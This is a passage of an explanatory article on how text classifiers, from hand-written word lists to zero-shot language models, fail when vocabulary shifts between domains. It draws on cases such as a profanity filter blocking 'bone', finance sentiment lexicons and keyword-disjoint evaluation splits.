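# How text classifiers cope when the vocabulary changes: keyword and zero-shot methods across topics and domains

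## Vocabulary shift and the two ways of classifying text

Text classification means sorting texts into classes by computer, such as email into spam and not spam, news stories into sections, or comments into those a site will publish and those it will hold back. A classifier that works on one body of text often does badly on another with different vocabulary. When the Society of Vertebrate Paleontology moved its 2020 annual meeting online, the meeting platform's ready-made profanity filter blocked "bone", "sexual" and "Hell" in written questions, according to Vice's *A Profanity Filter Banned the Word ‘Bone’ at a Paleontology Conference*. Smithsonian magazine's *Hypersensitive Profanity Filter Censors ‘Bone’ at Paleontology Conference* reports that when one researcher typed the name of the Hell Creek Formation, a body of rock known for its dinosaur fossils, the filter replaced "Hell" with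 asterisks.

The filter correctly matched the words on its list, which are rude in a school chat room but ordinary at a meeting about fossils.

In this field, a domain is a body of text with a common source, subject or style, such as film reviews or company reports. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, classified over 400 papers on how language systems cope with unfamiliar data and found no precise definition of a domain. The examples they collected range from letters and telephone calls to biomedical texts. Domains can differ in topic, which is what a text is about, but texts on the same topic can also differ in formality, date or the writers' dialect. Vocabulary shift is a change in which words appear in the texts, or in what those words indicate, between building a classifier and using it.

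### From a text to a label

The oldest method is to search a text for words from a hand-written list. A rule then turns the matches into a label, requiring one match, five, or some share of all the words in the text. The result depends heavily on who wrote the list and for what purpose. *What is BitChute?* (2020), a study of a video site that competes with YouTube, matched viewers' comments against Hatebase, a dictionary of hate terms, and 75.09% of the comments contained at least one term. With a filtered version of the dictionary, the figure was 10.03%.

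A bag-of-words model replaces the yes-or-no list with weights, which a training procedure sets from labelled examples. Each word *j* gets a weight *w*, the program counts how often the word occurs (*n*), and the score of a text is

score = *b* + *w*₁*n*₁ + *w*₂*n*₂ + …

where *b* is a constant. Above zero the text gets one label, below zero the other. Suppose that training on reviews of kitchen goods gave "sharp" a weight of +0.8, "leaks" a weight of −1.5, *b* a value of 0.1, and every other word a weight close to zero. Then "the blade is sharp but the lid leaks" scores about 0.1 + 0.8 − 1.5 = −0.6, a negative review. Word order plays no part, hence the "bag". Two properties of this sum matter a great deal later on. A word that never occurred in training has no weight and adds nothing to the score. And a word that did occur gets its weight from whichever examples it happened to appear in,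 whether or not it has anything to do with the class.

Lists and bag-of-words models are both keyword classifiers: they decide by the presence of particular words.

A zero-shot classifier is a language model that assigns labels from their names or descriptions, with no labelled examples of the task. Yin, Hay and Roth (2019), in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, point out that an ordinary trained classifier converts its classes into index numbers, so replacing the name "sports" with "class 3" would make no difference to it. A zero-shot classifier has no examples from which to learn what belongs in class 3, so it has to rely on the meaning of the label.

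There are several ways to get from a label's meaning to a score, and Aarab (2026), in *BTZSC*, compared four of them:

- An entailment model, which is a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, takes the text as its premise and a sentence like "this text is about sports" as the conclusion, and the label with the highest entailment score wins.
- An embedding model turns the text and each label description into a vector (a long list of numbers), and the classifier picks the label whose vector makes the smallest angle with the text's.
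- A reranker, a model built to sort search results by relevance, treats the text as the search query and the label descriptions as the documents.
- A prompted language model gets the text and the candidate labels as a multiple-choice question, and the option with the highest probability of coming next is the answer.

For the last of these, *“You” Is Not Toxic* (2026) gives a complete example. The prompt contains a question about whether a post is hate speech, a one-sentence definition (a direct attack on people over characteristics such as race, religion or disability), the post itself, and an instruction to answer with the single letter A or B. The wording of the label or the definition affects the outcome, sometimes by a lot.

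Zero-shot methods also depend on vocabulary, though less directly. Yin and colleagues included two older techniques as baselines. Word2Vec adds up vectors for the individual words in the text and in the label, while Explicit Semantic Analysis relates words to the titles of Wikipedia articles. On ten broad topics, Word2Vec was more accurate, at 35.7% against 28.6%. On texts about emergencies, where the labels were needs and problems such as "shelter" or "water supply", it scored lower, at 15.6 points against 26.0. Yin and colleagues suggest this is because "sports" lies close to "basketball" among word vectors, but "shelter" has hardly any close neighbours in the text of an emergency report, whereas Wikipedia connects it to "earthquake". Both techniques did very poorly on emotions. For example, the right label for "when my brother was very late in arriving home from work" is fear, which no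 single word in the text indicates.

People use "zero-shot" loosely, so two related terms need defining. A few-shot classifier is a language model given a handful of labelled examples in its prompt, without any change to the model itself. A fine-tuned classifier is a pretrained language model that has been changed by further training on labelled examples of the task. Examples improve results on the classes they come from but may help much less with others. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, Google's 2018 language model, on five of ten topics and tested it on all ten. Accuracy was 72.6% on the five topics with examples and 44.3% on the other five. When they trained the model on an entailment dataset before fine-tuning, accuracy was 70.9% and 52.1% respectively.

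### What can change between building and using

A little notation helps here. Write *x* for a text and *y* for its true class. How often each pairing of text and class turns up is a probability, p(x, y), and it splits in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y)

Here p(x) is how common each text is. The base rate, p(y), is the share of texts that truly belong to a class, and p(y|x) is the probability of the class given the text.

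Any of these can change. The thesis *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a translation system that was trained mostly on news articles and then has to handle social media comments. The texts, p(x), are different, though the job is arguably the same. The base rate can change when a doctor diagnoses influenza from symptoms, because influenza produces the same fever in July as in January, but far fewer of the feverish patients have it in July. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates a change in what a text indicates with American names for soft drinks, which vary by region, so the same word on an order slip can mean different drinks in different states.

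The names for these changes don't always mean the same thing across papers, so readers have to check the formula each time. "Covariate shift" reliably means a change in p(x) alone. In the thesis, "label shift" means a change in the base rate, but Hupkes and colleagues use it for a change in p(y|x), which they note others call "concept shift".

If only p(x) has changed, the correct labelling rule stays the same, and a good enough classifier could in principle keep working. If p(y|x) has changed, the old rule is wrong for some texts, however carefully the classifier was trained. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) concludes that dealing with such a change must involve a later phase of learning, possibly from new labelled examples. Hupkes and colleagues describe a partial workaround, which is to state the domain in the input. A prompt that includes the words "this is a review of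 mascara" is a different *x* from one that does not.

Vocabulary shift produces three sorts of failure, and they sit differently among these changes.

The simplest case is missing words, where the new texts express the class in words the classifier has no evidence about. A classifier for a newspaper's health pages, trained on stories up to the middle of 2019, has no weight for "Covid-19". Stories about Covid-19 are clearly health stories, so p(y|x) is unchanged, but p(x) has moved to a region where the training examples don't help.

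A known word can indicate something different in the new domain. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. This is a change in p(y|x), at least if *x* is the phrase alone. Reclaimed slurs are a harder example of this change. According to the thesis, "queer" can be an insult or a neutral self-description depending on the speaker, and even human annotators can find it difficult to judge without information about the speaker.

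An accidental association arises when a word happened to occur with a class in the training examples but no longer does. The sentence "I am a gay man" has received high toxicity scores because "gay" often occurred in abuse in the training comments, as Hupkes and colleagues report from earlier work. The word's meaning did not change after training, and it was never evidence of toxicity. In a well-known example from entailment data, crowd workers who had to write a sentence contradicting another one often just added "not" or "never", and models trained on their work performed poorly on sentences that contain a negation but contradict nothing. This matters for zero-shot classification because entailment models learn from data of this kind.

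How the last two are formally classified depends on what counts as *x*. For a bag-of-words model that has only the phrase "it doesn't run", p(y|x) has changed, but it has not changed for someone who sees the whole web page and knows the phrase is about mascara. Much of what looks like changing meaning therefore comes from context that the classifier discards or never received. Similarly, the probability that a comment containing "gay" is toxic is stable given the full sentence, but given only that word, it depends on who wrote the comments. A changed meaning and an accidental association can look identical from the errors alone, so telling them apart usually requires looking at the training examples.

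All of this assumes that the set of classes stays the same. The appearance of new classes is a related but separate problem, and *Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* (Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for handling it. An ordinary classifier must put every text into one of the classes it was trained on, so it always mislabels a text from a new class. The survey groups classes by what the classifier's builder had available. Some classes have labelled examples, which is the standard case. Others have examples but no class labels, and these go into a catch-all background class. Classes with a name but no examples call for zero-shot methods. The last group is classes nobody had thought of. "Open-set" methods usually attempt only to label texts from these classes "unknown", and the survey found no system for text that both discovers such classes and sorts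 texts into them.

The survey also separates semantic shift, where new classes appear, from background shift, where features unrelated to class change, such as formality. Vocabulary shift can come with either. Costache and colleagues warn that a detector meant to catch new classes may react to background shift instead and reject texts from a familiar class. They mention rare terms as a simple signal of new classes, but that signal alone cannot separate a new class from an old class in new words, because both produce rare terms.

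### When the topic is the label, and when it should not matter

When a newspaper sorts stories into sports and business, the label is the topic, so words like "goalkeeper" and "dividend" are the right evidence for a keyword classifier to use. Vocabulary shift causes errors here mainly because new players, companies and diseases appear, and their names have no weight until someone updates the list or retrains the model. Words such as "transfer" and "strike" can also change meaning, but other words in the story usually make the topic clear.

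Topic words, by contrast, should not affect the classification of genre, sentiment or hate speech. An editorial can be about football or interest rates, and a furious review can be about a film or a toaster. But the training procedure has no way to exclude topic words. If most of the angry reviews in the training examples are about printers, "printer" gets a negative weight, which even improves the score on a test set drawn from the same reviews. The problem appears only when the topic changes. The classifier then loses topic words that had helped it, and those that remain may push it towards the wrong label.

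The repairs therefore differ too. A topic classifier needs new words, while a sentiment or hate-speech classifier may need some of its words removed or more context for them. Lengthening its word list can make it perform worse.

Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh (2020), in *Are Chess Discussions Racist?*, ran two hate-speech classifiers on 681,995 comments from five YouTube chess channels, where people routinely describe black and white attacking, threatening and capturing each other. One classifier came from work on Twitter posts, and the other was a BERT model that they trained on posts from a white supremacist forum. The comments flagged as hate speech included a viewer's thanks for a beautiful attacking sequence that had kept black on the back foot. Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh think the words "black", "white", "attack" and "threat" may have triggered the classifiers, but they did not test this by removing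 the words.

### Counting the errors

How bad such a result is depends on which errors one counts. For example, a classifier might catch 80% of hateful comments and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones in each of two batches of 1,000 comments. The batches differ only in their base rate of hateful comments, which is 20% (200 comments) in the first and 2% (20 comments) in the second.

| | Base rate 20% | Base rate 2% |
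|---|---|---|
| Hateful, flagged | 160 | 16 |
| Hateful, missed | 40 | 4 |
| Harmless, flagged | 40 | 49 |
| Harmless, passed | 760 | 931 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| F1, hateful class | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| F1, harmless class | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Macro F1 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy | 92.0% | 94.7% |

Precision is the share of flagged comments that really are hateful: 160 out of 200 in the first batch, 16 out of 65 in the second. Recall is the share of hateful comments that the classifier flags, and it is 0.80 in both. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two,

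F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

which stays close to the lower of them, so a classifier cannot earn a high F1 by flagging everything or by flagging only one sure case. Macro F1 is the F1 of each class averaged with equal weight, however rare the class.

The classifier is equally good in both columns in the sense that matters to its designer. It treats a hateful comment the same way in each, and a harmless one too. Yet F1 for the hateful class falls by more than half, because there are now 49 harmless comments for every hateful one and a 5% error rate on a crowd that size swamps the 16 correct hits. Accuracy, meanwhile, goes up. When a paper reports that F1 dropped after a move to a new platform, some of the drop may be nothing more than this, and one needs the base rates of both domains to find out. (There is also a choice of what to compare with, the classifier's own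 earlier score or the score of one trained on the new domain; these give the source drop and the target drop.)

Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh labelled 1,000 of the flagged chess comments by hand and judged 82.4% to be false alarms, 11.9% to be real hate speech and the rest unclear, a precision of about 12%. The Twitter-trained classifier had flagged only 1.25% of all comments, and 87% of a sample of 100 of those were false alarms, so it wrongly flagged about 1.1% of all comments. That is a lower false-alarm rate than the 5% in the table. Much of the poor precision must therefore come from the rarity of hate speech on chess channels. Measuring how much the vocabulary of chess contributed would require the same classifier's false-alarm rate on ordinary tweets. Recall is unknown because they did not label a sample of the comments that were not flagged.

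Macro F1 is also the main measure in Aarab's comparison of zero-shot methods, which covers 38 models on 22 English datasets. The table lists the model of each kind with the highest average across all the datasets.

| Method | Best model | Topic | Sentiment | Intent | Emotion | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | DeBERTa-v3-large, trained on entailment data | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
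| Embedding | GTE-large-en-v1.5 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Reranker | Qwen3-Reranker-8B | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Prompted language model | Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.67 |

The columns can't be compared with each other because nearly all the sentiment datasets have two classes, while one of the emotion datasets has 32. Five of the eleven datasets in the "topic" column are about toxic or offensive comments, where topic in the ordinary sense should not matter. Aarab tested no models above 12 billion parameters because of speed and cost, so the table doesn't show how the largest models now in use would perform.

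A further problem with nearly every zero-shot result on public data is that the model may have seen the texts during pretraining. Aarab avoided models whose makers list these datasets as supervised training material, but cannot rule out that the texts were in the pretraining data, which companies only partly document. The IMDb film reviews in the benchmark have been public for years. If a model's pretraining included them, a good score on them is weak evidence of how the model would do on text from a domain that was new to it.

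## A general word list applied to company reports

Finance researchers have long asked whether investors can learn anything from the tone of a company's writing that the figures don't show. A common way to measure tone was to count negative words from the Harvard Psychosociological Dictionary, a list made for psychology and sociology. A decent reason for borrowing it was that researchers who write their own list can pick the words that give the result they want.

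Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, tested the list on 10-Ks, the annual reports that US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. They collected 50,115 reports, about 2.5 billion words, by 8,341 companies from 1994 to 2008. They left out tables and exhibits, which contain a lot of template text, such as a standard chief executive's certificate that includes "untrue", "omit" and "fraud" whatever the state of the company. They added inflected forms to the list, such as "accidents" for "accident", which expanded it from 2,005 words to 4,187. They measured a report's tone as the share of its words on the list, which averaged 3.79%.

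They then found that 73.8% of the matches came from words that are not usually negative in finance. Seven words (tax, costs, loss, capital, cost, expense and expenses) made up more than a quarter of all matches, and of these only "loss" is bad news in an annual report. "Board" and "vice" matched because company reports mention boards of directors and vice-presidents.

The 73.8% figure depends on Loughran and McDonald's own judgement of what each word usually means in a report, since they did not have readers label passages. Disagreeing with them about a few words would still leave a serious problem, because they considered 25 of the 30 most frequently matched words neutral, and those 25 account for almost half of the total.

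### When the matches are right and the meaning is wrong

These are changes in meaning, as with the profanity filter at the paleontology meeting, and they can't be detected from the number of hits. The Harvard list matched more than two and a half times as many negative words as the finance list that Loughran and McDonald later wrote, whose words made up 1.39% of a report on average.

The harm depends on which reports contain the wrong matches. "Tax" and "costs" occur in the vast majority of reports, so they mostly add noise, which makes a real relation between tone and share price harder to detect. Words specific to an industry can make tone seem related to share price when it isn't. "Mine" was the most common "negative" word in the reports of coal and precious-metal companies, and in the 1999 report of Coeur d'Alene Mines Corporation it supplied over 25% of all matches. "Cancer" ranked tenth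 for drug companies, "crude" seventh for oil companies, and "capital" first for banks. If mining shares had a bad year, a test using this list could wrongly suggest that gloomy reports precede falling share prices.

Loughran and McDonald (2015), in *The Use of Word Lists in Textual Analysis*, found faults similar to the Harvard list's in Diction, another general-purpose tool. Diction counts "respect", "security" and "power" as optimistic, and the words "not" and "no" made up over 45% of its pessimistic matches in 10-Ks.

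### What a finance list changed

To replace the Harvard list, Loughran and McDonald examined every word that occurred in at least 5% of the 10-Ks and judged each by its most likely use there. Their list has 2,337 negative words, of which 1,121 were also on the expanded Harvard list. The others include "restated", "litigation", "misstatement" and "felony". The Harvard list had therefore also failed by omitting negative words, though its many wrong matches hid this.

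They tested both lists against share prices. For each report, they subtracted the market's return from the company's return over four days from the filing date. If tone matters, reports with more negative words should be followed by lower returns. With company size, industry and several other factors held constant, the Harvard list showed no reliable relation to returns (a t-statistic of −1.35, where values beyond about 2 in either direction are unlikely to be chance). The finance list showed a reliable one, with a t-statistic of −2.64. Returns were about 0.2 percentage points lower for each extra negative word per hundred. All the factors together explained only about 2.5% of the variation in returns, so this is modest evidence for the finance list. It is also indirect, because share prices don't measure whether the list classifies a passage as a reader would.

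A change in the arithmetic helped as much as the new words. Instead of counting every match equally, Loughran and McDonald gave each word in a report the weight

weight = (1 + ln *n*) / (1 + ln *a*) × ln(*N* / *d*)

where *n* is how often the word occurs in the report, *a* is the average word count in that report, *N* is the number of reports and *d* is the number of reports that contain the word. The first factor reduces the effect of repetition, and the second reduces the effect of words that are everywhere. "Loss" appears in over 90% of reports, so its second factor is at most about 0.1. For "aggravates", which occurs ten times in the whole collection, it is about 8. With these weights the t-statistics were −3.16 for the Harvard list and −3.11 for the finance list, practically the same.

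This weighting works because most of the neutral words on the Harvard list are also very common. It has less effect on "mine", which appears in fewer reports and so keeps more of its weight. Loughran and McDonald still recommend the finance list for this reason.

The finance list also had less of an advantage in a collection of news stories about US companies, where the correlation between negative words and the same day's return was −0.039 for the Harvard list and −0.044 for the finance list. Even a truly negative word can indicate different things depending on who wrote it. Earlier research found that negative words in news stories preceded disappointing earnings, but in the 10-Ks, more negative words preceded earnings that were better than analysts expected, perhaps because managers were trying to lower expectations.

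### One list, two industries

An example with invented counts shows how both kinds of error affect precision and recall. Suppose an analyst flags every sentence that contains a word from a short negative list, which includes "loss", "decline" and "mine". She tries this on 1,000 sentences from retailers' reports and 1,000 from mining companies' reports. Each batch contains 200 sentences of real bad news, so base rates cannot explain any difference in the results between the two.

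| | Retailers | Mining | Mining, "mine" removed | Mining, new words added too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences flagged | 190 | 190 | 70 | 155 |
| Bad news, flagged | 150 | 60 | 60 | 130 |
| Bad news, missed | 50 | 140 | 140 | 70 |
| Harmless, flagged | 40 | 130 | 10 | 25 |
| Precision | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Recall | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.65 |

The list flags 190 sentences in each industry, but it works less well on the mining reports, where 120 of the flagged sentences are harmless and matched only because they contain "mine". Removing that word fixes precision but leaves recall at 0.30, because the mining companies report bad news in terms such as "flooded" and "suspended", which are not on the list. Adding those words raises recall to 0.65 but produces 15 more false alarms.

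The analyst can find the first fault by reading the flagged sentences. She can find the second only by reading sentences that the list did not flag, or by thinking of the missing words herself.

### How many words people think of

People are bad at thinking of keywords. In *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, King, Lam and Roberts (2017) asked 43 people, mostly political science undergraduates, to list keywords that would select Twitter posts about Obamacare, the 2010 US health insurance law, and leave out other posts. The 10,000 posts all contained the word "healthcare" and dated from around the time of the US Supreme Court's decision on the law. Participants could consult only a sample of the posts. King and colleagues repeated the exercise with the 2013 Boston Marathon bombings.

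No two participants wrote the same list. The median list had 8 words for Obamacare and 7 for the bombings. Of the 149 different words participants listed for Obamacare, 66% appeared on only one person's list, as did 59% of the 145 words for the bombings.

King and colleagues also checked whether the 43 Boston lists picked out similar posts. They collected the posts matching each list and scored their sentiment with a fixed dictionary that gives each word −1, 0 or +1. The average score ranged from strongly negative to clearly positive across the lists. Some lists mostly retrieved posts about the attack itself, while others retrieved expressions of community spirit. A researcher with only one of these lists would have had no sign that another would reverse the conclusion.

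The participants probably knew most of the words they left out. Nearly all the words on the combined list are easy to recognise as relevant once someone else has written them down. King and colleagues therefore leave the remembering to a computer and the choosing to a person:

1. The user picks a reference set of texts that are certainly about the subject, and a larger search set that may contain more of them.
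2. The program trains one or more classifiers to tell the two sets apart.
3. It runs them on the search set. Texts that a classifier wrongly assigns to the reference set must resemble it, so these become the likely new finds.
4. It ranks the words in the search set by how well they separate the likely finds from the rest, and shows the user two lists, one of words to include and one of words to exclude.
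5. The user chooses from both lists, and can then run the program again with the longer query.

To test it, they used posts with the hashtag #bostonbombings as the reference set. The search set held 4,291 other posts about the bombings and 9,892 posts that mentioned Boston in the days before them. They deleted the hashtag and the word "boston" from all the texts, and ran the program once without human help. The first words to include were "prayforboston", "fbi" and "arrest", among others, and the words to exclude were mostly about sport. The program made a bad mistake by excluding "tsarnaev", the bombers' surname, but most users would have spotted that at once. Its top 145 words had about the same recall as the 145 words from all 43 people combined, and generally better precision.

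The test was favourable because the bombings were a surprise, so the date cleanly separated relevant from irrelevant posts, and because about 30% of the search set was relevant. When King and colleagues reduced that share to 1%, precision fell quickly after the first few words. The method also depends on new words appearing alongside familiar ones. If a group of writers changed all their vocabulary at once, their posts would no longer resemble the reference set.

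A simpler kind of keyword expansion looks for words with similar meanings. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (Gray, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the Reserve Bank of Australia for searching notes from about 22,000 interviews with firms and other organisations. An economist who types "labour" and "workers" gets suggestions such as "workforce", "tradespeople" and "unskilled". These come from a Word2Vec model that the bank trained on the interview notes so that the suggestions would fit the way its staff write.

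### Lists against language models

A language model can recognise bad news even when the words used are not on any list. In *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI*, Bisharat and Hean (2026) compared three word-list tools, including the Loughran-McDonald list, with zero-shot language models on 2,264 sentences from financial news. Human annotators had labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative. Model sizes in the table are in billions of parameters.

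| Method | Accuracy | Macro F1 | F1, negative class |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBlob (general word list) | 54.3% | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| VADER (general word list) | 57.1% | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Loughran-McDonald list | 64.3% | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 3 (1B), zero-shot | 73.0% | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B), zero-shot | 82.3% | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Mistral (7B), zero-shot | 88.7% | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 (3B), zero-shot | 92.1% | 0.91 | 0.92 |
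| Claude Opus 4.5, zero-shot | 93.6% | 0.93 | 0.94 |

About 61% of the sentences are neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would beat both general lists on accuracy and come within about three points of the finance list. Even the smallest language model did much better. The differences among the top scores are less meaningful, and the gap between Claude and Qwen was not statistically significant. Some third-party models fine-tuned for finance scored above 97%, but at least two had these same sentences in their training data.

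The test puts the Loughran-McDonald list at a disadvantage because it uses the list to classify single sentences. Loughran and McDonald wrote it for counting words over a whole annual report, where the median length is 20,000 words. They left out "decrease" because falling costs are good and falling revenues are bad. Other words can make up for that omission over a long report, but a sentence that only states that sales decreased contains no negative match. The sentences are also easy, since Bisharat and Hean kept only those on which all the annotators agreed. They have been public since 2014, so the language models' pretraining data may have included them.

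Bisharat and Hean also scored 221 earnings announcements by 15 large US companies. Neither the lists' scores nor the language models' scores were significantly related to the next day's share price. That doesn't contradict the 2011 result, because the finance list's correlation with returns there was only −0.021. That is too small to detect in a sample of 221, where chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.07 in either direction.

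### Why people still use lists

One reason to use a word list is speed. *Hybrid News Sentiment Engine* (2026) reports that a word list takes under a millisecond per headline and needs no training data. When the Australian central bank adds a topic label, its zero-shot entailment model takes around two and a half hours of computing to classify the existing notes. The bank's system offers both methods.

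Lists are also easy to inspect and correct. King and colleagues point out that a keyword classifier may make more mistakes than a statistical one, but a user can see the reason for each mistake and fix it by adding or removing a word. Checking a list is usually quick because a few words produce most of the matches. In the 10-Ks, the 30 most frequent words from the Harvard list accounted for 58.7% of the matches, so reading those words in context for an hour would have exposed most of the problems.

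Similar mistakes by a language model can be harder to trace. The Australian system measures tone with FinBERT, a model fine-tuned on financial news. FinBERT scores higher wage growth as good news because, as Gray and colleagues explain, the annotators of its training data judged each sentence by its likely effect on a company's share price. An economist worried about inflation could easily misread that score, and couldn't correct it by deleting a word, as with a word list. A language model's decision can also depend on a single keyword. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) reports that a model selecting papers for a literature review accepted one on managing type 1 diabetes solely because it mentioned open-source software for delivering insulin.

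A word list gives the same counts every time anyone runs it on the same text. The University of Notre Dame's *Loughran-McDonald Master Dictionary w/ Sentiment Word Lists* is public and documented, and researchers still use it as a benchmark, as in *Bankruptcy Prediction from 10-K Narratives* (2026). Reproducing the counts exactly requires the same version of the dictionary, which has gained some abbreviations since 2018. What the counts mean can also change, and Gray and colleagues warn that even a change in the bank's drafting style could make its keyword lists less accurate.

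Once a word list is published, writers who care about their score can change their wording to improve it. Loughran and McDonald considered a short list of the words that moved share prices most, but expected managers to learn those words and avoid them. They chose a list of over two thousand words partly because managers would find it much harder to avoid.

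## Trained classifiers tested on keywords they have not seen

A trained classifier does not need anyone to think of keywords, but it has no weight for a word missing from its training examples, such as the name of a newly discovered phenomenon in physics.

Researchers usually split a dataset at random, train a classifier on one part and test it on the other. This hides the weakness, because most of the useful phrases in the test texts also occur in the training texts. In *Memorization vs. Generalization*, Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021) found overlap between training and test texts in several public datasets and warned that it can make memorisation look like generalisation.

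Sachan, Zaheer and Salakhutdinov (2018), in *Investigating the Working of Text Classifiers*, compared the random split with one that keeps the strongest phrases of the training texts out of the test texts. They did this with three datasets:

- about 1.1 million abstracts from arXiv, a public archive of research papers, in 127 subject categories
- about 2.5 million film reviews from the website IMDB, in five classes from most negative to most positive
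- a much-used set of 50,000 IMDB reviews, in two classes.

### How to keep the key phrases apart

The keyword-disjoint split takes five steps:

1. Train a naive Bayes classifier on the whole dataset. This is a simple bag-of-words model that estimates how common each phrase is in each class and treats the phrases as independent of each other. Here a phrase is anything from one to five words long.
2. Divide each phrase's weight by the lowest weight it has in any class, so that phrases common everywhere score low. Keep the top phrases for each class, 150 for an arXiv category and 1,500 for an IMDB class.
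3. For each class, draw a graph that links every key phrase to the documents containing it.
4. Find the connected parts of the graph. If one abstract contains "computer vision" and "image segmentation", and another contains "image segmentation" and "super resolution", the two are connected, and so is every other abstract with any of those phrases.
5. Put the documents in the largest connected part into the training set and all the others into the test set. If the test set is too small, start again with fewer phrases.

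The training and test documents of a class then share none of that class's key phrases. For computer vision, the training abstracts contained "image segmentation" and "super resolution", while the test abstracts contained "pose estimation" and "optical flow". Most single words still occurred in both sets. In the film reviews, for example, "good experience" was a training phrase and "nice experience" was a test phrase.

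### How far accuracy fell

The table gives accuracy in per cent on the random split, then on the keyword-disjoint split. Logistic regression is a bag-of-words model with learned weights. DocVec turns each document into a single vector, mostly ignoring word order. The last two models are neural networks. The CNN detects short patterns of words, and the BiLSTM processes the text word by word in both directions.

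| Classifier | arXiv, 127 classes | Large IMDB, 5 classes | Small IMDB, 2 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 57.6 → 40.4 | 54.9 → 41.6 | 89.8 → 79.3 |
| Logistic regression | 65.2 → 40.6 | 60.0 → 41.9 | 90.5 → 80.6 |
| DocVec | 62.6 → 38.9 | 55.9 → 44.4 | 88.6 → 82.8 |
| CNN | 65.8 → 46.0 | 50.5 → 44.1 | 89.6 → 80.5 |
| BiLSTM | 67.8 → 46.5 | 64.8 → 48.9 | 91.4 → 83.1 |

All the classifiers lost accuracy on all three datasets. Even on the small IMDB set, where the drops look modest, logistic regression's errors about doubled, from 9.5 to 19.4 per hundred reviews.

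The paper gives the BiLSTM's drop in accuracy on the large IMDB set as 18.9 points, but the reported accuracies of 64.8% and 48.9% differ by only 15.9. This misprint changes the comparison with logistic regression, which fell by 18.1 points on the same set. With the correct figure, the BiLSTM lost less than logistic regression on every dataset.

A small drop in score doesn't necessarily mean a classifier copes well. The CNN lost only 6.4 points on the large IMDB set, but it started below naive Bayes and finished well below the BiLSTM.

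### What an unseen phrase does to the score

Logistic regression adds up weights as described earlier for bag-of-words models, then turns the score into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Suppose a classifier decides whether an abstract is about computer vision. Its constant is −0.5, and training gave "image segmentation" a weight of +2.1. An abstract that contains this phrase, and otherwise only words with weights near zero, scores −0.5 + 2.1 = 1.6, a probability of 0.83. Another abstract is just as clearly about computer vision but instead uses the phrase "optical flow", which never occurred in training. That phrase adds 0, so the score stays at −0.5, the probability is 0.38, and the classifier rejects the abstract.

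Missing words cause the classifier to fail on the second abstract. With no evidence for or against computer vision, it relies on its constant, which largely reflects how common the class was in training.

Hand-written lists have the same problem. *Unsupervised Learning for Lexicon-Based Classification* (2016) shows that counting matches against two opposing word lists is a special case of naive Bayes, which assumes, among other things, that words missing from both lists are equally common in both classes. Logistic regression in effect makes the same assumption about any phrase absent from its training examples, but "optical flow" is plainly more common in one class than the other.

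Neural networks can partly handle words they have not seen in training because they start from word vectors. A network that has learned what "good" indicates will treat "nice" in much the same way, because the two words have similar vectors. *Text Classification with Few Examples using Controlled Generalization* (Mahabal, Baldridge and colleagues, 2019) describes this as the main way classifiers of the time handled unseen words.

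On film reviews, the vectors seem to matter more than word order, since DocVec came within 0.3 points of the BiLSTM on the disjoint split of the small IMDB set. But on the arXiv abstracts, DocVec did slightly worse than logistic regression. Word similarity may help less with technical phrases, since "optical" and "flow" can each belong to many fields.

### Three attempts to reduce the loss

Sachan and colleagues noticed that their networks learned the disjoint training set within one or two passes, and guessed that the networks were memorising its common keywords. Two of their remedies make memorising harder, and a third uses unlabelled test texts. The table shows a BiLSTM's accuracy with each remedy on the keyword-disjoint split.

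| Training method | arXiv | Large IMDB | Small IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.5 | 48.9 | 83.1 |
| Keyword anonymisation | 48.7 | 51.4 | 84.1 |
| Adaptive word dropout | 49.1 | 52.6 | 86.0 |
| Adversarial domain training | 45.1 | 47.3 | 82.2 |

Keyword anonymisation first uses a bag-of-words classifier to find the strongest phrases in the training texts. It then replaces one randomly chosen word in each occurrence of these phrases with the placeholder "ANON", and gives that placeholder a new random vector. "Image segmentation" might become "ANON segmentation" in one abstract and "image ANON" in the next. The network can no longer rely on the exact phrase, so it has to learn from the surrounding words, many of which also occur in the test texts.

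Sachan and colleagues illustrate this with an abstract about turbulence in the gas between stars. The ordinary network relied on a few words and chose the wrong category, while the network trained on anonymised texts gave weight to more of the context and chose the right one. This is only a single example.

Anonymisation lowers accuracy when the keywords haven't changed. On the random split of the small IMDB set, the BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 89.7%, because the phrases that anonymisation disrupts are good evidence there.

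Adaptive word dropout needs no separate search for keywords. At each training step, the program measures how strongly the network's error depends on each word's vector, and keeps a running average *A* for the word. It then deletes the word from training texts with probability

1 − √(*t* / *A*)

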